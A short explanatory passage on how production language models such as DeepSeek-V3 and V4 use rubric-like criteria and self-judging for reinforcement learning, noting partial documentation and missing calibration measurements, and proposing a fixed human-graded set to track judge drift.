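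*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems that use rubric-like criteria, and notes that developers often document these practices only partially. DeepSeek's reports are an example of this partial documentation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged its own answers to open-ended questions by combining several votes. Taking the majority of six votes raised its RewardBench accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%, but RewardBench accuracy measures only how often the model chose the better of two responses.

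*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives some detail on the later system, in which the policy judges its own answers. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its answers. DeepSeek credits this design with "highly robust scoring" and says it needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Its description of the method includes no measurement of calibration.

DeepSeek trained its specialist models with GRPO, which does not need scores to be comparable across prompts. A developer who wanted to filter data with such a judge would have to test it repeatedly, because the judge changes whenever the policy does. The developer could keep a fixed set of human-graded responses and have each new version of the judge score them. Any change in the scores must then come from the judge, since the responses are the same.
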